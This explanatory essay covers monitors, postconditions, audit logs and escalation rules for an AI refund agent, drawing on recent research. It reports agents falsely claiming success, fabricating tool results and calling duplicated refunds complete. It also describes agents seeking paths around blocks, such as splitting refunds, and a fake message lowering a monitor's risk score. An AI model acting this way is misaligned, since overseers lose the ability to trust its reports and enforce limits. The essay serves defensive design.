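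Even with perfect labels, an outsider may learn something from which calls the agent makes, because Costa and colleagues guarantee only that restricted data doesn't flow directly into a call. If refunds normally arrive within a minute and a fraud file makes the agent wait, the customer can guess that the shop suspects her, even though no email included anything from the file. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this implicit propagation, where data affects a decision without appearing in the result.

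### What a monitor can enforce

Some of these difficulties are inherent to monitoring. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". If a run breaks a safety property, some finite beginning of that run already breaks it, and no later step can repair the breach. The $1,000 daily limit and the lookup rule are both safety properties, because each is broken at a definite step and nothing afterwards can undo it.

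A ban on information flow is not a safety property. Whether the fraud file influenced the email depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. Checking that requires comparing several possible runs, and a monitor has only one. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after a file has been read, whatever they contain. The shop's labels are a more refined version of that rule. Software can check them, but they are still stricter than the ban itself, so they also block the harmless email.

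Monitors can enforce more rules if they can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses "edit automata", monitors that can also suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. The paper requires such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of a run that already obeyed the rule. It proves that edit automata can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

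To enforce the rule "An email follows every refund", for example, the monitor can hold back each refund until the agent has written the email and then release both. But the agent may need the refund's confirmation number to write the email. Ligatti and colleagues don't account for this, because they treat a run as a sequence of actions that return no results. It is easier for the shop to let the refund through and have the monitor insert a standard email if the agent doesn't send one.

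The rule requires the agent to notify the customer eventually but sets no deadline, so it doesn't specify when the monitor should insert the notification. The rule's verdict is still "open" a week after the refund. Schneider makes the same point about availability, where the requirement that nobody waits forever becomes a safety property only if it sets a maximum wait.

The shop could therefore require the email within ten minutes. If the refund goes through at 14:06 and no email is sent by 14:16, the rule is violated, and a later email can't undo the violation. Halting the agent wouldn't send the email, so the monitor should insert the standard email before the deadline, for example at 14:15.

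ContrAgent also offers deadlines that don't use a clock. A contract can require the email as the agent's next action, and ContrAgent then rejects anything else. If the contract only requires the email eventually, ContrAgent reminds the agent of a missing email when the session ends and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. Neither is enough if the agent crashes after the refund, because there may be no next action and no orderly end to the session. A deadline in minutes needs a timer that runs independently of the agent, because a monitor that runs only when the agent acts will miss a deadline that passes while the agent is inactive.

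## Postconditions: checking the outcome and the audit record

Suppose a customer receives order 9340, a $90 blender and a $150 coffee maker, and the blender is broken. The refund agent looks up the order, requests a $90 refund and emails the customer. Although the decision point allowed the refund and the agent took its steps in the right order, the customer may have received nothing, or $180 instead of $90.

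Three claims about this refund are easy to mix up, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shop approved the refund | The decision point's verdict | The request never reached the payment provider |
| The refund ran | The provider's response | The provider paid twice, or paid the wrong amount |
| The refund had the intended effect | The provider's ledger | Anything that the ledger doesn't cover |

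The agent's own account is poor evidence for all three. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the database on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly signal when they are done claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained.

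Better error messages help a lot. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents report a failure honestly when the tool's response signals one, and that adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. But after a timeout, the tool has no correct status to pass on, because it has no information about what happened.

### One report, two refunds

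Here is how the blender refund can go wrong without anyone lying:

- 14:06:00. The agent requests a $90 refund. The provider pays, but its reply gets lost.
- 14:06:30. The request times out, and the agent calls issue_refund again.
- 14:06:31. The provider pays another $90 and replies "success".
- 14:06:40. The agent reports that it has refunded $90.

The agent received one success message for $90, so its report is sincere. The two payments add up to $180, which is under the shop's $200 threshold and less than the customer paid for the order, so none of the limits stops the second one. A postcondition can catch it. In the style of Eiffel's contracts:

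```
ensure
    count(refunds with key = 7731) = 1
    refunded = old refunded + 90
    nothing else about the order or customer has changed
```

The enforcement point assigns a numeric key to the approved refund and sends the key with the request. Before the call, it must read `old refunded`, the order's earlier refund total.

Each line catches something the others miss. If the retry went out under a new key, the ledger has one entry for each key and the first line holds, but the total has risen by $180, so the second line fails. If the agent's refund never ran and a colleague refunded $90 on the same order by hand, the total is right but no entry has key 7731, so the first line fails. The last line catches changes that don't affect the total, such as a $20 store credit.

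The postcondition must read the system of record, which for payments is the provider's list of refunds. If it read the agent's report or the provider's last response instead, it would compare $90 with $90 and wrongly pass. The shop's own ledger may not be good enough either. If the shop's software adds an entry only when a reply arrives, the ledger is missing the first refund, because that reply was lost.

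### ToolGate: results that have to earn their place

Some postconditions check only what a tool returns. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give each tool a Hoare-style contract {P} t {Q} and keep a table S of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. A tool t may run only if S satisfies P. When it returns a result r, the table changes only if r passes Q:

Sₖ₊₁ = Update(Sₖ, r) if Q(Sₖ, r) holds, and Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ otherwise

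In one ToolGate example, a weather tool returns the temperature and conditions in New York but leaves out the humidity, which the postcondition Q requires. ToolGate discards the whole result, leaves the table unchanged and gets a complete answer from a second weather tool.

They removed the checks one at a time and measured how many tasks agents completed in three groups of MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tool servers:

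| | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| No precondition check | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| No postcondition check | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Neither | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| ToolChain*, the strongest rival | 51.5% | 34.2% |

The postcondition helped more than the precondition with both models. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls on this benchmark, 17.6% through preconditions and 11.8% through postconditions. More than half of the postcondition failures were empty results, which tools often return with a success status code. An agent that relied on that code would continue without any data.

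The three groups contain only 118 tasks, and the results concern task completion rather than harm. The paper's conclusion also describes ToolGate as a way to evaluate models, which doesn't match the system in the rest of the paper.

ToolGate's design has a more basic problem with refunds. Its postcondition protects only what the agent believes, so a well-formed result such as "success, $90" can pass even if the refund was wrong. When a result fails the check, ToolGate tries another tool. That is harmless with two weather services, but a shop with two payment tools could pay the customer twice.

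### Comparing what was approved with what changed

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, check the outcome itself. Before an action runs, the application lists the lasting changes it approves, A. Their system, EffectMatch, then collects the lasting changes that the action actually made, E, and classifies the result:

- Exact: the record of changes is complete and E = A.
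- Diverged: the record is complete and E ≠ A.
- Indeterminate: the system can't establish that the record is complete.

A and E are multisets, collections in which sequence doesn't matter but repeats count. For the blender, A contains one $90 refund on order 9340 and E contains two. If A and E were ordinary sets, the two refunds in E would count as one, and A and E would be equal.

The agent must not supply either list. If it derived A from its own tool call or reported E itself, it would be checking its own work.

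EffectMatch's main example is an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The update sets off a database trigger, which is code that runs automatically when a record changes, and the trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved. A program that rereads the invoice finds "paid" and misses the notification. EffectMatch runs the update inside a database transaction and holds the transaction open. The database logs every write in the transaction, including the trigger's, so the notification appears in E but not in A. EffectMatch then rolls back both writes before either becomes permanent.

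Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on twelve business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They had worked out the approved outcome of each task in advance from the request and the business rules. They made some runs omit a write, repeat one, alter a value or change an extra field. EffectMatch saved all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 wrong outcomes. A conventional workflow, which discards its changes whenever a tool reports an error, saved all 117 wrong outcomes and discarded 12 runs in which a repeated call had done no damage.

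Hidden triggers made the result wrong in 27 runs across three database tasks, and EffectMatch rejected all 27 runs. AgentSpec, the rule language for LangChain agents, allowed them all because its rule checked the text of the database command, which the triggers did not change. The same rule did stop all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command.

A better check before the action wouldn't have helped. Zhang and colleagues also built 38 pairs of actions that look identical in advance, but one action in each pair has a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the approver, allowed both actions in 8 pairs and withheld approval for both in the other 30, so it let through 8 hidden effects and held up 30 legitimate actions. Any approver faces this trade-off because it has to treat both actions in a pair the same way. Checking the outcome distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

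The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because, once A is right and E is complete, the check is only a test of equality. Writing A is the hard part, and only these fifteen tasks in the controlled tests had independently written approvals. EffectMatch also made no mistakes in a larger comparison with 206 tasks, but there A was the saved result of an earlier correct run, which a shop doesn't have for a new refund. A refund's approved outcome is easy to write because the order, amount and card are fixed before payment, but the approved outcome for "Clean up the duplicate customer records" would be much harder to write.

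The checks added a median of 1.08 milliseconds to each business task. On a PostgreSQL database, confirming that every route for changes was monitored raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

A shop can't keep a transaction open in a payment provider's database, though. If an outside service can recognise repeated requests, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved outcome, sends it with a key that stops it from taking effect twice, and then reads the result. If the provider still does something unapproved, such as refunding the wrong amount, EffectMatch can detect the mistake but can't undo it. Reversing it is a new action that needs its own approval.

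### When a missing entry proves nothing

Checking the ledger before retrying may not prevent the duplicate refund. If the agent checks at 14:06:35 and finds no refund, the request may never have arrived, the provider may still be processing it, or the provider may have paid before the ledger was updated.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action that should happen only once, using 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, frontier models told to act exactly once duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for the action's effect before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, the check found no effect, and the same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They did so in 74% of runs when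 the network delivered a request twice. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Li proves that an agent that always finishes its task cannot, on its own, prevent the service from acting twice when a request is slow. Suppose the first request is lost for good. The agent must eventually send a second one, say within ten minutes. Now suppose the first request is only slow and goes through after eleven minutes. For the first ten minutes, the agent can't tell the two cases apart, so it sends the second request here too, and the service acts twice.

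One way out is a guaranteed maximum processing time. If the provider finishes or drops every request within 90 seconds, and its list is never more than 120 seconds behind, an empty list proves that the 14:06:00 request failed only from 14:09:30. Assuming a single attempt, the first line of the postcondition then has these verdicts:

| Entries with key 7731 | Before 14:09:30 | From 14:09:30 |
|---|---|---|
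| None | Undecided | Violated |
| One | Undecided, because a second delivery may still be in progress | Satisfied |
| Two | Violated | Violated |

A check that returns only true or false would get the first row wrong and could trigger the retry that causes the duplicate. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) therefore add a third result, "unknown". If a check returns "unknown", their software waits and checks again. It retries the call only if the result is "false".

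However, few services document a maximum processing time. When Li let delays vary widely, with a few lasting up to two hours, even waiting an hour in each run worked less well than using keys.

These are idempotency keys. The service acts on each key at most once and answers a repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely retry without waiting. When Li made every service accept such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. (The sandbox treats refunds as naturally safe to repeat, so its duplicates come from actions like charges, posts and emails. The shop's partial refunds have no such protection.)

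In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Whether a model reuses a key can depend on how other strings are labelled. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna was given a valid key and a second, irrelevant one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two stronger models in the same family made no mistakes, but the shop shouldn't depend on that, so the enforcement point should attach the key.

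How the enforcement point makes the key also matters. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the action, its arguments and a block of time. A retry just after the block ends would get a new key, and the provider would pay again. Two genuine $90 refunds for separate broken blenders could get the same key, and the provider would pay only one. Taking the key from the approval avoids both problems, since the shop approves each refund once.

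While the postcondition is undecided, nothing that depends on the refund should go ahead. The agent can tell the customer that the shop is processing her refund but not that she has been paid. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) found that giving agents the results of such checks reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on average across 144 matched pairs of runs, though it made no difference to a GPT model that was already cautious about claiming success.

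### Effects that no database shows

A check that nothing else has changed can only cover places that software can inspect. For example, a refund might also cause the provider to text the customer or a warehouse printer to print a return label, and neither would appear in the list of refunds.

EffectMatch lists every route through which an action could cause a lasting change. If the system finds a route that is neither monitored nor blocked, it doesn't run the action. This works for a locked-down database but not for a payment provider, whose internal connections the shop can't inspect. The shop has to state what its check covers, such as the provider's refunds and the shop's own order records, and accept that "exact" applies only within that scope.

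Some actions leave almost no evidence. One of the social networks in Li's sandbox has no way to list posts, so an agent can't check whether a post went up after the request timed out. The shop can search the Sent folder for an email, but finding it there only shows that the mail server accepted it. The postcondition should therefore be "the mail server accepted one message to this address", not "the customer knows about her refund".

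A postcondition can also detect a change that the agent didn't make. Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on GitHub by changing an issue's title from outside while the system was updating the issue. EffectMatch detected the wrong title in all 40 runs and blocked further work, but it couldn't attribute the change to a particular request. The shop would have this problem if a colleague refunded $30 for a missing cable on order 9340 at the same moment as the agent's refund. The total would rise by $120, and the second line of the postcondition would fail although both refunds were correct. The check should list the new entries and match each one to an approved key before it raises an alarm.

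### One record before the payment and one after

The shop must also be able to show an auditor, or a customer who disputes the refund, what happened, so it needs a postcondition on the record itself. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a list of fields from compliance guidance: the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data it accessed and how sensitive they are, the operation, the result of the policy check, and a timestamp that nobody can change undetected. Under the same guidance, the record should be written at the time of the event, not reconstructed when the workflow ends.

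For a payment, one record isn't enough. Suppose the enforcement point writes its only record after the provider replies. If it crashes while waiting, the customer has $90 and the shop has no trace of why. If it writes the only record beforehand, the shop can't tell a completed refund from one that failed. So it should write two:

| Intent record, before the payment | Outcome record, after it |
|---|---|
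| Key 7731 | Key 7731 |
| Representative 41, refund agent, ticket number | The provider's response, or "timed out" |
| Order 9340, $90, original card | Matching ledger entries and when they were read |
| Verdict and version of the rules | Postcondition: satisfied, violated or undecided |

A crash now leaves an intent without an outcome, so the shop knows which key to look up. The audit postcondition requires that every approved intent have a final outcome within, say, an hour, that every refund in the provider's ledger match an intent, and that no two refunds match the same intent. The duplicate blender refund would violate the last condition, because both ledger entries would match the intent with key 7731.

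An agent's stated intent can also be checked against what it did. In *EPISTEME* (2026), a system for coding agents, the agent declares what each command is for, and the surrounding software records what the command did. If the agent declares a command read-only and a file changes, the software flags a contradiction. It writes these records call by call, so they survive if someone stops the agent midway, and keeps them outside the agent's workspace, so the agent can't edit them.

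### What a hash chain can reveal

To make tampering visible, many systems link their records with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row's hash covers its sequence number, its contents and the hash of the row before:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentsᵢ)

If someone changes the amount in row 12 from $180 to $90, the hash stored with that row no longer matches its contents. Each row's hash also depends on the hash before it, so hiding the change would require recomputing every hash from row 12 to the end of the log.

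Someone who controls the entire log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, leaving the chain internally consistent. The defence is to store the latest hash somewhere else, for example with an outside company. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI-designed genetic sequences and keeps a similar log, adds that the number of entries must also be stored elsewhere, because the chain remains valid if someone deletes the last ten rows.

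Hash-chained audit records don't have to conflict with privacy law. The row hashes in *aiAuthZ* cover a fingerprint of the sensitive contents rather than the contents themselves, so a shop could erase a customer's data and still verify the chain.

A hash chain can't reveal a record that the software never wrote. If a payment isn't logged, every hash remains correct. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and promises only that nobody can secretly alter the events it receives. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs that agent software kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

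That paper also notes that a single authenticated record of a forbidden action can disprove the claim "this agent never broke the rule", while supporting the claim takes independent records that would have shown any violation. At the shop, the provider's ledger is such a record for refunds, because the provider records each refund whether or not the shop's software does.

Audits also depend on which events the software records. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) introduced faults into 120 runs, such as an agent reusing an approval after a rollback, and added 120 normal runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faults. Records of everything that moved between the agent's context, memory and tools revealed 98.3%, with no false alarms, and took up about half a kilobyte each. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so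 98.3% is close to a best case. They also leave open the problem of an attacker who steers the agent onto an unlogged route.

### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to close that gap by connecting the record to the power to act. They divide the work among a Gateway, which approves or denies actions, an Effector, which carries them out, and a Recorder, which signs and stores the records. An execution consists of a contract C (who the agent acts for, what it may do and until when), a trace T, and the saved inputs R that someone would need to replay the run. It is valid if the data are well formed and five conditions hold:

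| Condition | What a validator checks | What it would catch at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I₁ | A signed approval starts the run under a contract in force at the time, and every action with an effect descends from it | A run that started under an expired grant |
| I₂ | Before each such action, the Gateway signed an "allow" that covers it, and the contract is still in force | A refund that skipped the Gateway |
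| I₃ | No action that follows from a "deny" has an effect | A refund paid after a refusal |
| I₄ | Each record contains the previous record's hash and a valid signature, in the right order | An altered or reordered record |
| I₅ₐ | Each record matches the saved inputs, rules and tool descriptions | A saved ledger reading that someone later replaced |

Rhodes and Kang prove that an execution can pass despite breaking one of the guarantees behind these conditions only if someone forged a signature, someone found two inputs with the same hash, or the deployment failed in one of three ways: an effect went unrecorded, the agent used an undeclared input, or the Recorder's clock ran backwards. Good cryptography makes the probability of a forgery or matching hashes negligible, but it doesn't reduce the risk of the deployment failures, which appear in their formula as separate terms that depend on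 how well a company runs its systems.

The unrecorded effect is the omission that hash chains can't reveal. Rhodes and Kang show that it can't happen under four assumptions:

1. Only the Effector's credentials can make a lasting change.
2. The Effector must get a signed receipt from the Recorder before it makes one.
3. No other credentials work.
4. Nobody has stolen the Recorder's signing key.

Only the Effector can make a change, and it can't act until the record exists, so every change has a record.

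The receipt comes before the payment, so it proves only that the payment was intended. If the Effector crashes between the two, the trace contains a refund that never happened. The conditions also don't distinguish a sensible refund from a mistaken one. If the Gateway approves the agent's retry as a new call, both $90 payments have a valid approval and a signed record, and the execution satisfies all five conditions. The shop still needs the check against the provider's ledger.

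In a prototype on a single machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, and a typical trace of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes. The validator rejected every trace in which Rhodes and Kang had bypassed the Gateway or altered a record, 10,000 of each. They note that this follows from the design and only confirms that the mechanism works. (Both work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the paper.)

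The assumption about credentials is the one most likely to fail in an ordinary company. The refund agent may have no payment key, but the representative can issue refunds by hand, and her manager may have a password for the provider's website. Either of them can pay a customer without leaving a record in the trace. To make the assumption true, the shop has to route the staff system's refunds through the Effector and remove the right to issue refunds from every login to the provider's website.

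## Blocking, pausing and escalating before an action takes effect

One afternoon, the refund agent makes three requests that can't go straight to the payment provider. The first would take a customer to $540 in 30 days. The second is for $90, but the ledger has timed out. The third is for $240 on a broken espresso machine, and the shop requires approval above $200. Each calls for a different response:

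| Response | The action | The agent | The task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The enforcement point drops the request | Gets a refusal with a reason and carries on | Continues without this action |
| Pause | The enforcement point holds the request | Waits, or works on another ticket | Resumes when a stated condition comes true, such as the ledger responding |
| Escalate | The enforcement point holds the request | Waits for someone else's decision | Resumes when a person approves the request, rejects it or returns it for changes |

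Software can end a pause, unlike an escalation, which only a person can end. A pause also needs a deadline, because without one the action can stay blocked without anyone noticing.

Blocking, pausing or escalating an action doesn't have to count as a failure. Song defines a set of acceptable outcomes for each task, which can include a justified abstention or escalation. If the shop counted only completed refunds as successes, agents that find ways around the checks would score higher.

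### What to tell a blocked agent

The reason for a refusal goes back into the model's input, so it affects what the agent does next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents by design look for another path after a denial. If the reply is only "error", the model may treat the refusal as a network fault and try again. If it is "over $200", the model may split the refund in two. A better reply identifies the rule, whether a retry could succeed and what the agent may do instead:

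```
code     CUSTOMER_LIMIT
retry    no
next     tell the customer, or ask for a review
```

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a stable reason code with every decision. It also separates conflicting evidence from evidence that is missing, expired or unknown. Software can reread an expired total, but a person probably needs to resolve a disagreement between two ledgers.

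The reply should leave out anything the customer must not learn, because the agent may repeat it. If the fraud team has flagged her account, the code should be only REVIEW_REQUIRED.

Some agents will keep trying after an action is blocked. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, limits these attempts with a retry budget. The budget is part of a "runtime assurance contract", a policy that determines how new evidence changes an agent's authority during a task. Each retry after a recoverable failure uses one unit, as does each switch to a different component. When the budget reaches zero, the system can only escalate, hold the task in a safe state or stop.

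The shop should attach this budget to the order, not to the exact arguments. Otherwise requests for $180, $179 and $178 would each get a new budget. A series of changing amounts can also be an attempt to find the limit. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a monitoring system, RiskGate, that treats steadily increasing transfers to one destination as a sign of probing.

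### Hard rules, soft rules and recovery

Refusing every action that breaks any rule would be too strict for rules whose brief violation does no harm. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, therefore divides an agent's obligations into hard and soft ones:

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

P contains the preconditions for starting the session, I the rules about the agent's state, G the rules about its actions, and R the recovery map. A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but an agent may break a soft rule if it complies again within k steps. Bhardwaj's hard rules include spending limits and bans on revealing personal data, while keeping a professional tone is a soft rule.

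For the refund agent, the $500 customer limit is a hard rule. A soft rule could be that the agent has at most five tickets open at once, with k = 3. The recovery map, which covers only soft rules, takes a broken rule and the current state and returns a short list of corrective actions. With six tickets open, the list might be "hand the newest ticket to another agent". If no other agent is free, the map has no entry for that state, so the monitor reports a failed recovery and leaves the problem to a person or to the software that coordinates the agents.

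A system can also chain recovery steps, trying each a limited number of times before moving to the next. The steps can escalate from changing the prompt to reducing the agent's autonomy, and then to calling a person or ending the session. Bhardwaj's monitor resets the attempt count once the agent complies again. This suits soft rules, but the retry count for blocked refunds shouldn't work this way, because a harmless order lookup between two attempts would reset it.

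In Bhardwaj's experiments, the software responded to a soft violation by calling the model again, at most once per turn, with a prompt that named the broken rules and explained how to fix the answer. It logged hard violations but took no other action. Logging is enough to measure how often agents break rules, but it doesn't stop a forbidden refund from being paid, so a hard rule about an action has to be a precondition.

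*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that some agent frameworks offer no way to deny an action before it runs, and the accompanying software includes a table showing where enforcement is impossible. A company should consult such a table before it calls a rule hard.

### Recovery that loosens the rules

Marín and Chaudhary object to one kind of recovery, in which software responds to a violation by relaxing the threshold. Suppose the shop stops an agent that issues more than ten refunds an hour, and "recovery" means raising that threshold. The safety margin is

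d = (τ − x) / τ

where τ is the threshold and x is the measured value. With τ = 10 and x = 12, the margin is −0.2, so the alarm goes off. The software raises τ to 15, and the margin becomes +0.2 although the agent is still issuing 12 refunds an hour. Someone sending false claims can then push the rate to 17, wait for the next increase, and continue. (In RiskGate, x measures how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, but the arithmetic is the same.)

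Marín and Chaudhary allow automatic interventions to tighten a threshold or stop the agent, but never to loosen anything. They argue that wrongly allowing an action is worse than wrongly blocking one. The shop can still pay a wrongly blocked refund later, but it may never recover the money from a fraudulent one.

Marín and Chaudhary make a good argument against self-loosening thresholds, but it doesn't rule out recovery in general. They direct it at Bhardwaj's R, which they interpret as threshold relaxation. Bhardwaj defines R as a list of corrective actions, so the objection applies only if someone makes "raise the limit" one of those actions. Handing over a ticket, rereading a stale total or asking the model to rewrite an email changes no threshold. Marín and Chaudhary also accept escalation as a form of recovery, and they allow a person to loosen a rule on the record or software to learn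 a better threshold slowly from many outcomes.

The second way is less safe than it sounds. RiskGate's learning method tries several thresholds and favours those that earn the highest reward. A correct block earns 1.5 points and a correct approval 0.5, while a missed anomaly costs 1 point and a wrongful block costs 2. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, blocking earns more than allowing only when

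1.5p − 2(1 − p) > −p + 0.5(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 50%. RiskGate would therefore learn to let through an action with a 40% chance of being fraudulent. This contradicts the paper's own argument that missed fraud costs far more than a wrongful block. Marín and Chaudhary haven't tested the system empirically, so nobody knows how much damage these rewards would do in practice.

### When to allow, block or ask

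The shop can work out its own thresholds from its own costs. Suppose a customer claims that her parcel arrived damaged, and p is the probability that refunding her would break the shop's rule against paying false claims. A wrongful payment costs the shop $500, including the fraud it encourages. A wrongful block costs $20 in lost goodwill. A review costs $5 and, for now, always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

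- Allow: 500p
- Block: 20(1 − p)
- Escalate: 5

Allowing is cheaper than escalating when 500p < 5, or p < 1%. Blocking is cheaper than escalating when 20(1 − p) < 5, or p > 75%. Between 1% and 75%, the shop should escalate to a person. At p = 10%, for example, allowing costs $50 on average, blocking costs $18 and escalating costs $5.

If p is the probability of harm, h the harm, b the cost of a wrongful block and r the cost of a review, the shop should allow an action when p is below r/h, block it when p is above 1 − r/b, and send it for review in between. Raising the harm to $5,000 would lower the first threshold to 0.1% and leave the second at 75%. With a harm of $500 and no reviewer, the shop should block once 500p exceeds 20(1 − p), at about 3.8%, which is far below RiskGate's 50%.

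*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the threshold for asking a person an open question. The formula doesn't settle it, because the shop still has to estimate p. This is easy for the $500 customer limit, since p is 0 or 1 once the ledger has responded. For a damage claim, p is a guess based on photos, past claims and perhaps a model's output. The $240 refund for the espresso machine goes to a person whatever p is, because the agent has no authority to approve it.

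### A low score cannot waive a rule

If p comes from a model that reads the customer's messages, the customer can influence it. Zabolotnii cites a system that halted a tool call if a monitoring model scored its risk at 3 out of 10 or higher. A fake user message lowered the mean score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold of 3.

Zabolotnii's contract therefore separates scores from gates. A gate is a mandatory assertion, such as "the customer's total is current" or "a qualified reviewer has approved this". The agent may act only if every applicable gate returns true. Scores can help decide which cases a person sees, but, as in AIRGuard, a good score can't make up for a failed gate.

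The alternative is to add up several weighted risk scores and block the action if the total is too high. In one vendor's introductory example, software quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. An 85% likelihood that the message is asking for someone's password adds only 0.38, so the message gets through if nothing else adds to its score.

Zabolotnii compared adding scores with using gates on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to change a file. With the example's weights, adding scores let through 56 of the 63 faults that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have been sent for review. After he tuned the threshold with hindsight, adding scores matched the gates on every case. For yes-or-no signals like these, matching the gates requires a threshold no higher than the smallest weight, so that any single warning stops the action, as it would with gates.

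Gates can stop only the dangers they check for. On 124 further cases, written by another vendor's model that had not seen the system, the gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of 79 faults.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer approves a fraction m of the bad refunds she sees and rejects a fraction f of the good ones. Escalating then costs

5 + 500pm + 20(1 − p)f

and the range in which it is worth asking her becomes narrower:

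| Reviewer | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1% | 75% |
| Approves 10% of bad refunds, rejects 5% of good ones | 1.3% | 20% |
| Approves 50% of bad refunds, rejects no good ones | 2% | 5.6% |

If she approves more than 74% of the bad refunds, asking her is never worth $5, even if she approves every good one. The upper threshold falls fastest because a careless approval costs the most when fraud is likely.

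A second AI agent may be a cheaper reviewer, but it can make the same mistakes as the first. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj ran 6,000 retail and financial tasks in which one agent handed its work to another and both used the same small model, Mistral Small. Both agents failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%. That share fell to 79% when the second agent used another company's model. Neither agent was formally reviewing the other, and bad work from the first may have caused some of the second's failures. But the pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately, so a second copy of the model may not catch what the first one missed.

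### Approval fatigue

Human reviewers also get worse as approval requests become more frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the prompt what she was approving. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

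Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when pressed for time. A long run of approvals may reflect habit, so the shop shouldn't treat it as evidence that a rule is unnecessary. The shop could measure m directly by adding a few fake refunds to the queue that the reviewer should reject and counting how many the reviewer approves.

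Both sources deal mainly with software work, and neither measures how quickly reviewers' error rates rise. But the simple cost rule treats m as fixed, so any such rise undermines it. If the shop lowers the allow threshold from 1% to 0.5%, its representative gets more requests, most of them harmless, and may review each one less carefully.

An agent can ask for approval less often if its actions inside a sandbox are approved automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that this cut approval prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code, by 84%. Sandboxing doesn't help with refunds, because they always have an effect outside the sandbox. An "always allow" button also reduces prompts, but it extends the agent's authority to later cases that nobody has reviewed.

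The cost rule is an example of risk-adaptive screening, in which software asks only about risky actions. In May 2026, the *Reframing* paper found this approach only in academic work. By August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had described commercial coding agents that come close by combining reusable permission rules with automated review. However, it cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

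### A full queue and an unanswered request

Suppose a representative can review 20 refunds an hour and her agents escalate 25 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 40 requests are waiting, which is two hours of work. Each review now delays another one, so its effective cost is more than $5. If that cost is $15, the thresholds become 3% and 25%. Above about $19, no uncertain case is worth sending to her.

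This adjustment minimises the average cost, but someone can exploit it by filing forty false tickets, which would fill the queue and raise the allow threshold, letting riskier refunds through without review. Marín and Chaudhary's argument against self-loosening thresholds applies here too. When the queue is full, the software can reasonably block more refunds, but it shouldn't allow more. This protection costs the shop money, because blocking a refund with a 1% chance of fraud costs $19.80 on average, compared with $5 for allowing it.

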